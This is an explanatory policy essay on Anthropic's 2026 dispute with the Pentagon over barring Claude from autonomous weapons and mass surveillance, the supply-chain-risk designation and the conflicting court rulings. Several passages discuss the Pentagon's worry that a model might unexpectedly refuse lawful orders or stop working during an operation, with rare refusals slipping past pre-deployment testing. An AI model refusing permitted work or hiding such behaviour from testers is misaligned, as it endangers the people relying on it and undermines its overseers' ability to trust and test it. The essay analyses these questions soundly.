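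Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a binding treaty. The main talks operate by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. According to CNAS (2023), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position there. The phrase is undefined, which lets Pentagon reviewers decide case by case, and if a treaty used it, every other government could do the same. The talks have also focused on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, so even a strict treaty might not cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets to people.

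## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California struck down one version of that designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. Neither court based its ruling on how reliable an AI model has to be before it can control a weapon.

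### From contract to blacklist

The military began using Claude in 2024. A year later Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of similar size. Anthropic's terms already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance, and the company says it knows of no objection from the Pentagon at the time.

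The Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, while negotiating with Anthropic over putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic offered to loosen all but two of its restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny.

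Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or take over Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They aren't quite contradictory, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry about its supplier.

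On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. The next day the US went to war with Iran, and Claude was reportedly still running inside the Maven targeting system.

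Negotiations continued even then. On March 4 the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement, and on March 6 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

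### A claim about reliability and a claim about rights

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives a separate reason for each exclusion. The company believes that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The first reason is mainly a factual claim about Anthropic's product, which tests could support or undermine, while the second is a value judgement.

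Anthropic's public statements offered little evidence that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" but cited no error rate or test result. In its brief's account of the negotiations, the company added that Claude can be inaccurate and unpredictable, and that an error could kill US service members or civilians. Soldiers can also be unpredictable and make fatal errors, and these statements don't show how often Claude would choose the wrong target or what error rate would be tolerable.

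Outside evidence gives the claim some support. In the Google researchers' test of easy questions, even the best models did worse when they had to be right every time, mostly because they misread images. A weapon that chose its own targets might have to interpret thousands of images. But the test doesn't measure how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

Anthropic is probably right about a language model that controls a weapon in a crowded city. The case is less clear for a system that shoots down drones attacking a ship on the open sea, where a false alarm is less likely to kill a bystander and a delay could sink the ship. Amodei's definition covers both weapons, because both choose and attack targets without human involvement.

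Even good test results might not have ended the disagreement. Suppose a drone controlled by Claude hit a civilian truck by mistake in one of every 1,000 strikes, while human crews did so in one of every 500. The Pentagon could call the drone reliable enough because it made this mistake half as often. Anthropic could disagree because a single flaw might cause hundreds of drones to attack the wrong trucks on the same day.

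In his statement, Amodei did not give an error rate at which Anthropic would drop its objection, so the Pentagon couldn't tell what test result would satisfy the company. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The two sides could have started that work by agreeing on a pass mark.

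The objection to surveillance would still apply to a better model, and might be stronger. Amodei's example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

Before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal, WFMD reports. He may have meant something narrower by "mass surveillance" than Amodei did. If the Pentagon doesn't count analyzing purchased records as mass surveillance, its assurance doesn't cover the practice that worried Anthropic most.

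Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrow. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and objected only to systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely". The limit would allow a model to recommend targets to hurried officers as long as a person made the final decision, so it would not have kept Claude out of Maven before the strike on the school at Minab.

### The Pentagon's case

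Parnell also said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Both sides could oppose such weapons and still fail to agree on excluding them, because a commander who launches a swarm of drones is involved even if the drones then choose their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 could permit that swarm if reviewers found the level of human judgement "appropriate", while Anthropic would exclude it. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either of its concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

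The larger disagreement was about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). This argument is serious because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and other suppliers might have worse reasons for their limits. For example, a company with many customers in China could forbid the Pentagon from using its model to defend Taiwan.

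The Pentagon also argued that a supplier's limits make operations less predictable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Parnell said that permission to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes would prevent the company from "jeopardizing critical military operations". If an enemy jams the radio link to a group of drones during an attack, for example, the crew needs to know whether the model will continue the attack, send the drones home or refuse to act because no human is in control.

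In the memo supporting the designation, Michael, the chief negotiator, cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports in the court record say the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei says the company has never objected to a particular military operation.

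### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic replied that it couldn't interfere, because once the military deploys Claude on its classified systems, the company can't see how anyone uses the model, change it or disable it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, accepted that the two restrictions were contractual and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically after deployment. This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic could shut down a model during a battle.

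Anthropic's limits also had a weakness. If the company couldn't see how the military used Claude, it couldn't check whether the military was respecting those limits and had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

Future versions of Claude are a harder problem. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. According to Anthropic's brief, the government tests every model before deployment. Testers would quickly notice a model that refused one military request in 10, but if it refused one in 10,000, they would have to try about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a refusal.

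The Pentagon was right to worry about that, but a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not solve it, because a model can refuse a request or fail unexpectedly even if its developer wants it to obey. The Pentagon would have to test a replacement model just as thoroughly.

A lawful use of AI can also be unreliable. An army may lawfully use a model to calculate where artillery shells will land, but if the model gets one calculation in 50 badly wrong, it will endanger the army's own troops. The Pentagon has its own safety procedures and doesn't claim that every lawful use is safe, but its procedures let a sufficiently senior official accept any level of risk.

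Both sides agreed that the simplest remedy was for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Amodei called the choice of contractor the Pentagon's prerogative and offered to help with the transition. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. The courts therefore had to decide what else the government could do to a company that declined its business.

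### Why both rulings can stand

Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also reached opposite results.

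| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date and judges | August 27, Judge Lin | September 25, by two votes to one |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law specific to the Pentagon | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under that law? | No. Openly insisting on contract restrictions did not fit the definition | Yes. Anthropic could manipulate how Claude works, whatever its motives |
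| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No. It excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the wider ban on business with military contractors and the government-wide ban | Left the designation in force |

Both rulings can stand because they concerned different designations under different laws. Congress gave the Washington appeals court sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin could not overturn the designation made under it. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and a higher court may have to resolve that.

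Anthropic therefore remains barred from Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling lets them use it for other customers, but some may stop anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

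The appeals judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or spy on its users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the other words in the list point to deliberate subversion and deception. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

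Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. In its brief, Anthropic cites a Senate report that discussed the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Henderson's reading seems more natural, since almost any developer "manipulates" its model by training a new version. But the majority's concern is also reasonable, because a model that unexpectedly refused orders could endanger troops even if its developer meant well.

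The Pentagon's claim of urgency is less convincing. The 2018 law normally gives a company advance notice and 30 days to respond. Hegseth skipped both by citing an urgent national security interest, yet he allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on March 19 and Hegseth considered and rejected its objections in June.

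The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's responsibility, which was the closest it came to saying who should set a threshold. It emphasised the risk that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail, but it did not decide how often a less constrained model may attack the wrong people. Lin did not leave that decision to Anthropic either, since the Pentagon remained free under her ruling to replace Claude with a model whose developer had set no such limits.

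On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The government can also appeal against Lin's decision.

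### What other developers accepted

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". Under that policy, Google, OpenAI and xAI would face the same demand in any new contract. OpenAI's public usage policy forbids customers from using its models to develop weapons, but a government contract can have different terms. Anthropic also had an addendum for government customers.

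OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that". Techdirt, which quotes the remark from a transcript reviewed by CNBC, criticised him for leaving such decisions entirely to Hegseth. Amodei's position on individual operations was close to Altman's, as he also said that the military makes military decisions. Amodei wanted to exclude two kinds of use in advance, not to approve or veto each mission.

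Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, and so did former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers. Their support suggests that the dispute didn't simply divide technology companies from the military.

Anthropic had unusual bargaining power in February because, until shortly before the supply-chain risk designation, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) also reports that military staff liked Claude for its ease of use. Once the Pentagon can choose among several models, one company's refusal will mainly affect which model the Pentagon buys.

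Claude's replacement could be worse for civilians. The blacklisting removes Claude from work that Anthropic permitted, such as intelligence analysis, as well as from the two uses it opposed. If Claude mislabelled a civilian building once in 5,000 reports and its replacement did so once in 1,000, analysts would have five times as many errors to catch. Anthropic used similar reasoning the same month, when it dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors continued.

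A refusal may still be worthwhile if it persuades other developers to adopt the same limit. The appeals ruling makes that less likely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat itself.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to deliberate on such questions, rather than leaving them to companies or the Pentagon. Amodei's argument that it is dangerous for the government to buy Americans' location records and analyse them with AI also supports legislation by Congress. A law could stop every agency from doing this, whereas Anthropic's contract could restrict only the use of Claude.

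On March 5, leaders in national security, business, civil society and technology wrote to the heads of the House and Senate armed services committees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) shows that they were worried about using a supply-chain law against a domestic company. Congress could fix that problem by limiting the law to sabotage and deception, but that would not determine which autonomous weapons are safe enough to use.

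Congress could require a person to approve each target in a populated area, or make the Pentagon report a weapon's measured error rate to the armed services committees before using the weapon. Members can hold closed hearings, so they can act even when test results are classified. However, a rule written for today's models could quickly become outdated.

The Pentagon's preferred contract wording would make such a law easier to apply. If every supplier agrees to "all lawful uses" and Congress then prohibits a use, none of those contracts cover it any longer, and the Pentagon doesn't have to renegotiate with each company.
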